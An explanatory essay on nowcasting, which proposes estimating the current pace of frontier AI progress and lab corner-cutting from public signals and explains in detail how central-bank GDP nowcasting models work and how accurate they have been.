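# Nowcasting frontier AI progress and detecting racing from observable signals

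## What nowcasting is and what it would estimate about frontier AI

Nowcasting is estimating the present, or the very recent past, before complete data are available. Its best-known use in economics is estimating gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Statistical agencies publish the first GDP figure for a quarter only after the quarter has ended. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) puts the wait at about four weeks in the United States and the United Kingdom, six in Japan and eight in Canada. Central banks have to make decisions in the meantime, so they estimate the figure from data already published, such as industrial production, job numbers and business surveys, and revise the estimate as more data arrive.

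Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, is harder to nowcast than GDP. The companies that build these models, known as frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), can have a model for months before the public sees it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that labs often use models for their own research and testing before releasing them, and that the most capable versions appear inside the labs first. Even after a model is released, no agency publishes an official figure for how far AI advanced that quarter. An economist can check a GDP nowcast against such a figure within weeks, but someone who misjudges the pace of AI may never find out, or at least not from any single number.

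### Nowcasts, forecasts and dashboards

A forecast of GDP concerns next year's growth, while a nowcast concerns growth in the quarter now under way or just finished. It may seem odd that anyone has to predict the present. Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012), in *Nowcasting with Daily Data*, explain it by comparison with the weather: a weather forecaster knows what today is like and only has to predict tomorrow, whereas an economist has to predict today as well, and even last month. (Economists usually stretch the term to cover the very near future too, so the border with forecasting is a little blurred.)

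Leading indicators and dashboards are similar to nowcasts. A leading indicator is a series that tends to turn before the economy does, such as building permits. A nowcast may well include one, but alone it can only suggest a direction and doesn't estimate the economy's current state. A dashboard shows many series side by side and leaves the reader to weigh them by judgement when they conflict. A nowcasting model has explicit weights and produces one estimate, which anyone can later compare with the outcome. Central banks once used something closer to a dashboard, combining a few simple models with a good deal of judgement. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues write that analysts working this way risked relying too heavily on outdated signals, or on timely but unreliable ones, and that nobody could evaluate such an informal procedure afterwards.

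The target variable is the quantity a nowcast tries to estimate, such as this quarter's GDP growth. The publication lag is the time between an event and the appearance of data about it. A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. Because agencies keep revising their figures, a nowcasting model can perform very well on today's revised data but much worse on the data that were available when the nowcast would have been made. A fair test therefore uses the vintage from that date.

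### What the target would be

Compute means computing power, which AI labs use both to train models and to run them. Before releasing a model, a lab trains it by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task uses some compute every time. A benchmark is a set of test problems with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a test from 2020 that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. When a lab releases a major model, it usually also publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities and the safety tests the lab ran.

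An AI nowcast could estimate either of two things. The first is the pace of capability, or how quickly the best models are improving right now. This estimate has to specify which models it covers, because the best model available to the public may be quite different from the best model that exists, and most people worried about frontier AI want to know about the latter.

The other target is corner-cutting, which means a lab doing less safety work than it has promised, or than it would do without competitive pressure. It is one part of racing, the broader habit of developing faster or less carefully because of what rivals are doing or seem to be doing. Corner-cutting is much the harder of the two targets to estimate, because nobody can observe what a lab would have done without rivals. It is easier to check whether a lab has kept its promises, because an outsider can compare its published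 commitments with the safety work described in its system cards.

Four kinds of public signal might bear on these targets, though none of them measures safety work. Benchmark results are the most direct evidence about capability, but they come only after the model exists and usually after its release. Compute purchases come earlier, since a lab needs the chips before it can train on them. Hiring is also an early signal of what a lab intends to work on. The last signal is release cadence, meaning how often a lab releases models. Shorter intervals between releases could reflect faster progress, less time spent on testing, or a decision to ship smaller updates more often.

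Some signals also deserve more trust than others. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals of where AI is heading, and specific predicted dates for human-level AI as low in robustness. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. They add that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

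A GDP nowcaster learns how much weight to give each data series by comparing its values over many past quarters with the official GDP figures published later. AI progress has no such official figure, so there is nothing obvious to fit the weights to. One way around this is to choose a substitute target that is eventually published, such as the score that the best model now inside a lab will receive on an agreed scale when it is released. Estimates could then be checked against the published scores, but this target would leave out any model that a lab uses internally and never releases.

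### Who would use the estimates

Governments are the most obvious users of a nowcast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials need to know when to step in, and that they should do so before anyone builds systems that are directly catastrophic or that can automate AI research. Without visibility into development, officials might not learn that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until a lab had already released it. The paper proposes requiring developers to report on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting whistleblowers. A nowcast from public data would be a weaker substitute, but it would need no new law.

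Mehta proposes a more mechanical use, borrowed from bank regulation. Since the 2008 financial crisis, international rules have let regulators make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy, with the credit-to-GDP gap as the reference number. Mehta's equivalent for AI, the Capability Surge Index, would mainly track a measure that multiplies a model's training compute by factors for how autonomously it can act and how widely it reaches. The index would use the recent rate of change in this measure, summed across the major labs, supplemented by benchmark trends and whether models had crossed thresholds on tests for dangerous capabilities. When the index rose quickly, labs would face stricter requirements, such as more independent audits and limits on the speed of deployment. The requirements would relax in calmer periods. The regulator would have to respond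 publicly to the index but would keep the final say.

The index is a proposal that nobody has built. Mehta concedes that it could not by itself distinguish competitive racing from a genuine acceleration across the sector, but argues that the credit gap cannot distinguish a dangerous credit boom from healthy financial growth either, and regulators still find it useful. That seems a fair defence of an index meant to prompt debate, but it would be a poor defence of one presented as a way to detect racing.

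Other users have smaller decisions to make. A science ministry has to set the size of its research grants, which depends on how much compute a serious experiment now needs. Investors and research funders have to divide money among projects that would produce results at different times. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners in general choose in advance some observable events that would prompt them to rethink their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects alone, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They warn that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

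However, the same report is cautious about what such signals achieve. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but none of those milestones alone changed policy dramatically. A better estimate of the present helps only institutions prepared to act on it.

### From weather to GDP to AI

The word "nowcasting" comes from meteorology, where it was in use by the mid-1970s. In 1981 the meteorologist Keith Browning defined it as a detailed description of the current weather together with a prediction of changes over the next few hours. The *Nowcasting Guidelines* of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, use a 2010 definition that covers the period from the present to six hours ahead.

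Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small with bringing the word "nowcasting" into economics. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) traces the first use of that paper's model to a project that the US Federal Reserve Board started in 2003, and names a 2005 paper by Martin Evans as another origin of the formal approach. The innovation was a single statistical model that could take in many data series at once, each with its own lag, and show how every new release changed the estimate. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund built their own versions, and by 2023 almost every central bank in the world had a nowcasting model.

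People were measuring AI's inputs well before anyone proposed doing it systematically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, mentions an early, much-cited finding by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute used in AI training doubled roughly every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. But the measurements were scattered, and there was little agreement about which mattered.

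Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, proposed what they believed was the first research agenda for the subject. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then rate the items on it. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the final round, scoring each research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The high-ranking items included the quality of performance metrics, how to make forecasts useful for action, and how to validate forecasts that have only partly come due. The experts found statistical methods more promising than expert judgement, though many saw value in combining them. Twelve people are weak evidence of a consensus, and the agenda was about the future more than the present, but those three priorities are close to what an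 AI nowcast would have to get right.

The agenda also illustrates why the choice of target matters. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Most other predictions about AI have been inaccurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be because forecasters tried to predict something like "machine intelligence", which has no accepted measure, whereas chess had a rating system already in wide use.

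A year later, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic focused on the present in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments manage the economy with statistics such as inflation but learn about AI by occasionally convening experts, which is too slow. Their proposal distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Governments would track benchmark progress, research publications, the deployment of AI systems and the harm they do, and which organisations hold the talent, data and compute. They thought that tracking talent, data and compute might sometimes give an earlier warning than performance scores would.

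Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, governments would study the systems any ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limits the plan's use for nowcasting, because an early-warning system would have little evidence about the most capable models while they are still inside the labs. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, officials would keep being surprised and legislate in a hurry, and private interests would fund the missing measurements and shape them to commercial ends.

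### What exists so far

Outside organisations have done much of the measuring since then. The research group Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, data centres, chip owners and AI companies. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models of different generations can be compared even when they were not tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for combining benchmarks in this way and uses it to extrapolate future capability. As a check, it shows that the same extrapolation made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

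These scales already yield estimates of pace. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without that ability is 6 points a year. In a separate analysis of four capability metrics, Epoch AI finds that several clearly accelerated at around the same time, but warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Another scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All of these measures describe models that someone outside the lab has been able to test.

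A few people estimate what is happening now inside the labs by judgement. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author guesses that AI tools make engineering work about 1.6 times as fast but speed up AI progress overall by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one of several inputs. This is a nowcast in the plain sense, but it has no formal model, so nobody can trace how new data should change the 1.6 estimate.

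Nobody appears to have published a full nowcast of frontier AI like those central banks use, with one model that takes in several kinds of data as they appear, updates its estimate at each release and builds up a record that others can score. The closest thing is a description by Sarma and colleagues, who say the field lacks real-time indicators of rapid capability gains. They imagine a portfolio of statistical models running on compute spending, benchmark results, hiring and investment plans, with human analysts adjusting the output, and they compare this approach to quantitative finance. They also want it to include data on how labs use their own models, and since those data are proprietary, they conclude that the labs are best placed to run it.

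## How a central bank's model turns scattered data into one estimate

There are two main ways to build a GDP nowcast. One is to estimate the parts of GDP separately, such as consumer spending and exports, and add them up. The other is to assume that most economic series move with a hidden variable, roughly the strength of the economy, and to estimate that variable from all of them at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta adds up parts, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates hidden variables. (Both are regional branches of the US central bank.)

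### Bridge equations and GDPNow

A bridge equation is a regression that connects a quarterly figure to a monthly one. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues give the basic form:

GDP growth = α + β × x + e

Here x is the quarterly growth of a monthly indicator, such as industrial production. α and β are constants, and e is the error, the part of GDP growth that the indicator doesn't account for. Economists choose α and β by least squares, which means they find the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors over past quarters, for which they know both x and GDP growth.

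The value of x has to cover the whole quarter, but partway through the quarter the indicator may be available for only one month. An auxiliary model, often one that uses only the indicator's own past values, forecasts the other months. The forecaster combines the published and forecast months into x and puts it into the equation.

GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed model designed by Higgins (2014), estimates 13 components of GDP and combines them with the same weighting method that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for the official figure. To fill in missing months, it first condenses 126 monthly series into one index of economic momentum. It then forecasts a series' growth in a missing month from that series' recent growth and the present and past values of the index (Atlanta Fed, *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model*, 2025).

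Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, works through a real case from October 2025. The task was to estimate third-quarter investment in business structures, leaving out mines and oil wells. The monthly indicator was spending on private nonresidential construction, adjusted for prices. Since 1985 the quarterly growth rates of the two series have had a correlation of 0.97, and the bridge equation was

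growth in structures investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending

with both growth rates annualised. A perfect bridge would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1, so this one is very good. The model had construction data only for July, though. The Census Bureau had not released the report due on 1 October because of a government shutdown, as investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Q3 estimate* (2025) noted. GDPNow therefore forecast August and September, using index values of −0.14 and −0.31, where 0 is an average month. With those months filled in, construction spending was shrinking at an annual rate of 6.8%, and the bridge equation gave 0.95 + 0.97 × (−6.8) = −5.6%.

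Oil and gas wells had their own bridge equation. Mines have no monthly indicator, so a simple model extrapolated from past quarters. Weighting the three pieces by their share of spending gave −6.3% for all structures. GDPNow then blended this with −1.7%, the forecast of a model that uses only past quarterly data on the components of GDP. The bridge estimate got a weight of 87.5% and the quarterly model 12.5%, for a final figure of −5.8%.

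These weights depend on how accurate each method has been at the same stage of past quarters. At the end of July, when almost no third-quarter data existed, the bridge estimate for structures had a weight of only 21%. Some components never get a good monthly indicator. The bridge estimate for federal spending still had a weight of only 38% in October.

The great advantage of this design is that anyone can follow the arithmetic, using a spreadsheet the Atlanta Fed publishes. But Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues call bridge equations "partial" models. A bridge equation doesn't predict each new figure from all the data already published, so it can't separate the surprising part of a release from the part that earlier data implied. It also needs a different set-up whenever the pattern of missing months changes. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, add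 that a forecaster who models the components separately can't get a consistent probability range for the total.

### Dynamic factor models

In a recession, hiring, factory output and retail sales all tend to fall together. A dynamic factor model attributes this to a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that drives many observed series at once. With one factor, the model consists of two equations:

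xᵢₜ = λᵢ fₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = a fₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In the upper equation, xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t, such as retail sales growth in September. Economists first rescale the series so that they all have an average of zero and the same spread. The factor in month t, fₜ, has no i because it is the same for every series. The loading, λᵢ, is a constant that measures how strongly series i moves with the factor. The series-specific error, eᵢₜ, covers everything that affects only series i, such as a strike in one industry or a mistake in a survey.

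The lower equation describes how the factor changes over time. The constant a is the share of last month's factor that carries over into this month. A slump fades slowly if a is 0.9, and last month's factor has no effect on this month's if a is 0. The last term, uₜ, is the new shock that hits the whole economy in month t. Models with several factors have the same form, but λᵢ becomes a list of loadings and a becomes a table of numbers.

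Most versions add a third equation that lets each series-specific error depend on its own previous value. The Atlanta Fed made this change to GDPNow's index in 2018 because errors in a monthly survey of manufacturers tended to persist. The model had been treating each month's error as new information about the whole economy, which caused large and somewhat predictable jumps in the nowcast when the survey came out.

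The model assumes that the series-specific errors are unrelated to one another, so whatever the series have in common must come from the factor. In real data the errors are somewhat correlated, but Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues report that small correlations cause no additional problems. They also find that most successful GDP nowcasts have needed only one factor.

A computer can estimate the loadings and the factor even though nobody has observed the factor. A weighted average of many series gives a rough first estimate of the factor, because the series-specific errors largely cancel out. The computer then alternates between estimating the loadings from the current factor and estimating the factor from the new loadings, until the fit stops improving. GDP is one of the series in the model, so its loading converts the estimated factor into a growth rate.

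### The Kalman filter, one update at a time

The Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers also use to track aircraft and spacecraft, updates the factor as data arrive. At each step it predicts the factor's current value from the previous estimate, then corrects the prediction with new measurements. How far it moves towards each measurement depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. USAFA ECE's *Scalar Kalman Filter*, a set of engineering course notes, compares this to combining readings from two sensors, one of which is the prediction.

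Suppose that the current estimate of GDP growth is 2.0%, with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. A new indicator now reads 4.0%, but it is a noisy one, with an error variance of 3. The weight on the new reading is

weight = variance of estimate ÷ (variance of estimate + error variance of indicator) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25

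News is the difference between a data release and the model's prediction of it, here 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points. The revision is the weight times the news, 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5 points, so the estimate rises to 2.5%. The estimate's variance falls by a quarter, to 0.75.

Then a second indicator reads 1.0%. It is more reliable than the first, with an error variance of 1.5, so its weight is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1.5), or one third. The model had predicted 2.5%, so the news is −1.5 points and the revision is one third of that, or −0.5 points. The estimate returns to 2.0%, and its variance falls to 0.5.

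The estimate is back where it started, but it is more certain. If the indicators had arrived in the opposite order, the final estimate and variance would be the same, but the revisions would be −0.4 and +0.4 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The effect a nowcaster attributes to a release therefore depends partly on what came out before it.

The example also shows a weakness, because the variance fell even though the two indicators disagreed badly. In the basic filter, the variance depends only on the error variances the modeller supplies, not on the readings. If those error variances are too small, or if the two indicators share a source of error, the model will understate the uncertainty in its estimate.

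### The ragged edge and quarterly data

The ragged edge is the uneven end of a dataset whose series are published at different times. On 5 September 2025, for instance, a US nowcaster had employment figures and a survey of manufacturers for August, trade and construction data for July, and GDP only for the quarter that ended in June.

The Kalman filter updates the August factor with whatever August data exist and skips any series that has no August figure. The model can still predict the missing figure by multiplying the factor by the series' loading, and when the real figure arrives, the difference between the two is the news. A companion algorithm, the Kalman smoother, also revises the estimates for earlier months. A late trade figure for July changes the estimate of July's factor and, because the factor persists, the estimates for August and September too.

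The first figures for a new month can change the estimate a lot. The survey of manufacturers released on 2 September 2025 gave GDPNow's index its first August value, which was well below the earlier forecast. Partly as a result, the nowcast fell from 3.5% to 3.0% that day. The August value recovered as other data came in.

Quarterly series need one more device. The model treats GDP as a monthly series that statisticians publish only every third month, and it links the quarterly figure to the hidden monthly ones. O'Keeffe and Petrova write the formula out for the first quarter of 2025:

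Q1 growth ≈ ⅓ Nov + ⅔ Dec + 1 Jan + ⅔ Feb + ⅓ Mar

where each month stands for growth over the month before. The weights look odd, but they follow from comparing the average level of one quarter with the average level of the previous one. If output rises by 0.3% in January and is otherwise flat, all three months of the quarter are 0.3% higher, so quarterly growth is 0.3%. If the same rise comes in March, only one month of the three is higher, and quarterly growth is 0.1%. Growth in November and December counts because it lifts the first quarter above the average of the fourth.

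### From news to revisions

A real model handles dozens of releases in the same way as the two in the example. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues show that the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum:

revision = weight₁ × news₁ + weight₂ × news₂ + …

If every release matches its prediction exactly, the nowcast doesn't move, however good or bad the figures look. The weights depend on how closely a series is related to GDP and on which month it describes.

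*Just Released* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives an example. The bank's model predicted that US employers had added 184,600 jobs in March 2016, and the official figure was 215,000. The difference, called the news, was 30,400 jobs. It was multiplied by a weight of 0.000098 percentage points per thousand jobs, which raised the nowcast by 0.003 percentage points. Even one of the most closely watched figures in economics can have almost no effect on the nowcast when it is close to the model's prediction.

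Weights also change over the quarter. Economists distinguish hard data, which measure output or employment, for example, from soft data, which come from surveys of what businesses and households think. Soft data are less precise but arrive sooner. O'Keeffe and Petrova find that surveys affect a nowcast most at the start of a quarter, and that their weights fall to zero by the end, when hard data are available.

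Adding more series doesn't always help. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues report that the headline figure from each official report is usually enough and detailed breakdowns by industry add very little. Daily and weekly data, such as share prices, haven't improved GDP nowcasts either, because their short-term movements have little to do with the real economy. A series that closely duplicates another can make the estimate worse, because the two will have related errors, which the model may treat as a common factor. If an algorithm chooses the series, its selection can change from month to month for trivial reasons, because economic data are so highly correlated. Many modellers simply use the indicators that financial markets react to.

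### The New York Fed's 2023 model

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast, a dynamic factor model, in April 2016. The bank suspended the model in September 2021 because the pandemic had produced such extreme data. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the redesigned version, which the New York Fed's Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center was still publishing in August 2026.

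The model uses 35 series, including GDP, with data going back to January 1985. Thirty-two are monthly and three are quarterly. They cover jobs, manufacturing, housing, retail sales, trade, incomes, prices and business surveys. The team dropped two of the old version's series: the share of industrial capacity in use, because it moved too closely with industrial production, and the producer price index, because of inconsistencies in its data.

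Five factors drive these series. A global factor affects all of them, a soft factor affects the surveys, a labour factor affects the job-market data, and a nominal factor affects prices and other series measured in current dollars. The fifth, a COVID factor, is active only from March to September 2020. Economists decided that the pandemic was a new kind of shock and chose the factor's dates, so the supposedly automatic model still contains human judgement. The factors can also influence one another with a delay, which the old version did not allow.

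The model also includes a slow-moving trend for the economy's long-run growth rate. Each month the trend equals its previous value plus a small random step. Average US growth has declined gradually, particularly in the early 2000s, and without this trend the model's forecasts would keep returning to an average that no longer applies.

The largest change is that volatility, the typical size of the shocks, can now drift up or down over time, whereas the old version held it fixed. If one series starts to produce large errors, the model raises the error variance of that series, which reduces its influence on the nowcast. If many related series do so together, as when the whole economy becomes erratic, the model raises the variance of the factor they share, and the nowcast responds more strongly to new data. In the worked example, raising the error variance of the first indicator from 3 to 9 would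 cut its weight from 0.25 to 0.1, while raising the variance of the current estimate from 1 to 3 would instead double the weight to 0.5.

Drifting volatility changes too slowly to capture a single extreme month, so the model handles outliers separately. Each shock has a multiplier that normally equals 1 but can occasionally jump to between 2 and 5. This lets the model treat an extreme figure as a one-off event without changing how it treats ordinary surprises.

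The bank updates the nowcast every Friday and re-estimates the model's parameters at the start of each quarter. It publishes ranges meant to contain the official figure 50% and 68% of the time, and breaks down each week's change by type of data. In a reconstruction of what the model would have produced from 2017 to 2019, surveys accounted for 21% of the movement in the nowcast, more than any other category. In 2021 and 2022, 19% of the movement came from changes to the model's parameters and outlier settings, compared with about 6% in 2017–2019.

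### When the two designs disagree

The same figure can move the Atlanta and New York nowcasts in opposite directions. Imports tend to rise when the economy is strong, so an unexpectedly high import figure raises the New York nowcast. But GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending, and the same figure lowers Atlanta's GDPNow. Higgins gives an example from early September 2025, when a jump in July's imports raised the New York estimate modestly but cut trade's contribution to growth in GDPNow from 0.69 points to about a quarter of a point.

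The gap was far larger that spring, when companies were stockpiling foreign goods ahead of new tariffs. O'Keeffe and Petrova compared the New York Fed's model with their own, a factor model constrained by the accounting rules of GDP. On 18 April 2025, the New York model estimated first-quarter growth at 2.58%, and theirs estimated it at −3.16%. News about January's imports alone had lowered their estimate by 2.01 percentage points. They knew this might be misleading, because stockpiled goods eventually appear in GDP as inventories and cancel out the imports. Without the import surprises for December and January, their estimate was −0.79%. The official figure as of that September was −0.6%.

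GDPNow had another problem that quarter, despite accounting rules. Gold imports surged in January 2025, and the standard model subtracted them from growth like any other import, even though the BEA leaves this gold out of its GDP calculation. In March, the Atlanta Fed introduced a version that excludes gold, and it made that version the standard model at the end of April. A bridge with a long record of accuracy can still fail when the monthly indicator starts to include something that the official figure doesn't.

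GDPNow can work this way only because GDP is by definition the sum of its components. AI progress has no such formula, so the factor model is the more natural design to borrow.

### What the method needs

The factor approach relies on economic series moving together over the business cycle and on booms and slumps lasting for a while. If the series did not move together, there would be no common factor, and the average of many series would be mostly noise. Moving together is not enough if the series do so because they are versions of the same measurement.

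Persistence allows the model to fill in the ragged edge. If persistence were low, July's data would be almost no help in estimating September. Persistence can change over time. The coefficient on the previous month in GDPNow's index fell from 0.39 in March 2020 to 0.22 in October 2025, which Higgins attributes to the pandemic.

The method also needs long histories. Every series has a loading and an error variance to estimate, and a loading estimated from a few calm years may be wrong in a recession. The old New York model used only the latest 15 years of data. Almuzara and colleagues went back to 1985 to include more recessions and recoveries, which they could do only because the trend and the changing volatility allow for how the economy of the 1980s differed. The dataset can include a new series, since the Kalman filter skips blanks at the beginning of a series as easily as at the end,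 but there will be little data for estimating how to weight it.

Finally, the method needs a target that someone eventually publishes, because both the bridge equations and GDP's loading on the factor are estimated from past GDP figures. Economists can estimate a factor without a target. The Chicago Fed National Activity Index, for example, summarises many monthly series in a single number, with 0 for average growth. But the index is measured in standard deviations, so an economist needs a long record of it alongside official GDP figures to convert a reading of −0.3 into a rate of GDP growth.

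## How accurate economic nowcasts have been

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a GDP figure for every quarter, so anyone can check how far off a nowcast was. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page, the model's final nowcasts missed the first official figure by an average of 0.77 percentage points between the third quarter of 2011 and the second quarter of 2025. The root-mean-squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was higher, at 1.17 points, because a few quarters were much worse than the rest.

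The BEA quotes growth at an annual rate, which is roughly four times the change over the quarter, so a miss of 0.77 points is only about 0.2% of a quarter's output. But the US economy usually grows at around 2% a year, so a 0.77-point error can easily make an ordinary quarter look weak or strong.

GDPNow's accuracy has improved a little. The Atlanta Fed earlier reported an average error of 0.82 points and a root-mean-squared error of 1.22 through the third quarter of 2022. Together, the old and new figures imply an average error of about 0.6 points over the next eleven quarters, even though they include early 2025, when GDPNow had its largest miss since 2020.

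### Comparisons with forecasters and simple guesses

The average of many professional forecasts tends to be more accurate than an individual forecast, so it is a hard standard for a nowcast to beat. In 2016 the Atlanta Fed compared GDPNow with the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists over nearly five years, using nowcasts from about two weeks before each GDP release to match the survey's timing. GDPNow's average error was 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.60 for the survey average. GDPNow was more accurate than 43 of the 49 economists, although it differed from the consensus more than 45 of them did. The economists who differed most from the consensus tended to be the least accurate.

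A difference of 0.04 points over so few quarters doesn't show that either method is better. The Atlanta Fed itself finds no "compelling evidence" that GDPNow beats professional forecasters, though GDPNow does well against other conventional statistical models.

GDPNow has also become less accurate since the pandemic. In slides from October 2025, Higgins puts the average error of the final nowcast at 0.49 points for 2014–2019 and 0.65 for 2021 to mid-2025, leaving out a few quarters with unusual data. The error for consumer spending doubled. Consumer spending, trade and inventories were all more volatile after 2020 than in the two decades before, but their swings partly cancelled out, so GDP growth as a whole was no more volatile. This could make GDPNow less accurate because it estimates each part separately, and the errors in the parts may not cancel out in the same way.

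The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) give the nowcasts for four more recent quarters, in percent:

| Quarter | First nowcast | Final nowcast | First official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

GDPNow's final nowcasts in the table missed by 0.8 points on average. A forecast that each quarter would repeat the previous quarter's first official figure would have missed by 2.0 points on average. Four quarters is a very small sample, but GDPNow clearly improved on that simple forecast.

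Prediction-market traders did only slightly better than GDPNow in the worst of the four quarters. The day before the release for the fourth quarter of 2025, traders on Kalshi expected growth of 2.8% and GDPNow estimated 3.0%, according to *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. The official figure was 1.4%. The two estimates weren't independent, since the traders could look up GDPNow.

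### Errors before and after the pandemic

A nowcast should improve as a quarter's data arrive. In the table above, the average miss fell from 1.3 points for the first nowcast to 0.8 for the last. But later nowcasts aren't always more accurate. GDPNow stood at 2.0% in late March 2026, the growth rate the BEA later announced, and then drifted down to 1.2%.

Almuzara and colleagues tested the New York Fed's 2023 model in the same way. They reconstructed the nowcasts it would have produced each week since 2006, using the vintages of data available at the time. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the root-mean-squared error before taking the root:

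| Period | Two months before the GDP release | One month before | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2006 – Q4 2019 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Q4 2020 – Q1 2023 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Before the pandemic, errors shrank as more data came in, as they should. The final figure of 1.3 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.1 points. The old model's final figure was 1.5, so the redesign helped only slightly in normal times. After the pandemic, the final figure was 7.7, which corresponds to a typical miss of 2.8 points, and the last month of data made the nowcasts slightly worse.

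The later period has only ten quarters, and one of them, the first quarter of 2022, accounts for about two fifths of the total squared error. The reconstructed nowcast for that quarter was 4.1%, and the BEA's first estimate was −1.4%. The result is still poor, because guessing 2% every quarter, roughly the economy's long-run growth rate, would have given a mean squared error of 9.0, not much worse than the model's 7.7.

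GDPNow did far better over the same ten quarters. Its final nowcasts, as listed in the St. Louis Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) data, had a mean squared error of about 1.9 when compared with the BEA's first figures. GDPNow also produced those numbers in real time, whereas the New York economists designed their model afterwards. The difference in accuracy is probably due in part to what each model estimates. In early 2022 consumers kept spending, and GDP fell mainly because of trade and inventories. A model that estimates the common strength in many series could easily show a healthy economy in that period, while one that adds up the parts of GDP would show the fall. Higgins thinks adding up the parts is probably most useful close to the GDP release, when most of the source data are out.

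### The 2020 collapse and the suspended nowcast

The New York Fed suspended its original nowcast from September 2021 to September 2023 because the pandemic's extreme data had made the model hard to estimate. In April 2020, US employers cut 20.2 million jobs. In a model with fixed volatility, a few months like that can dominate decades of ordinary data and distort the weights the model later uses in normal months.

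The bank's account of how the 2023 model handles that spring is also a reconstruction. It uses the data that were available each week, but the economists already knew about the pandemic when they designed the model and its COVID factor.

Even with this help, the estimate swung widely. On 3 April 2020 the reconstructed estimate for the second quarter was −2.2%. Two weeks later, weak manufacturing surveys had lowered it to −16.4%. In early May the April job figures lowered it to −143.1%, which is impossible if taken literally, since an economy can't lose more than all of its output. Better surveys and job figures then raised it to a final value of about −36%, compared with the BEA's first figure of −32.9%.

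The model's uncertainty ranges were also much too narrow. By the end of that quarter, the range meant to contain the BEA's official figure 68% of the time was only 2.8 percentage points wide, and the figure fell well outside it. For the third quarter, the range was 2.7 points wide, and the final estimate of 24.9% was 8.2 points too low.

The 2008 financial crisis unfolded more slowly, but the reconstructed model still reacted late. Its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008 rose to 2.7% on 10 October, less than a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, because import prices had been lower than the model predicted. The estimate ended at −2.6%, while the BEA's first figure was −3.8% and its third was −6.3%.

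### Gold imports in early 2025

GDPNow's estimate of US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from +2.3% to −1.5% on 28 February, after a preliminary report showed a surge in January's imports. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, explains that much of the surge was gold, which GDPNow wrongly subtracted from growth. Owners were moving the gold from foreign vaults to American ones in case of tariffs.

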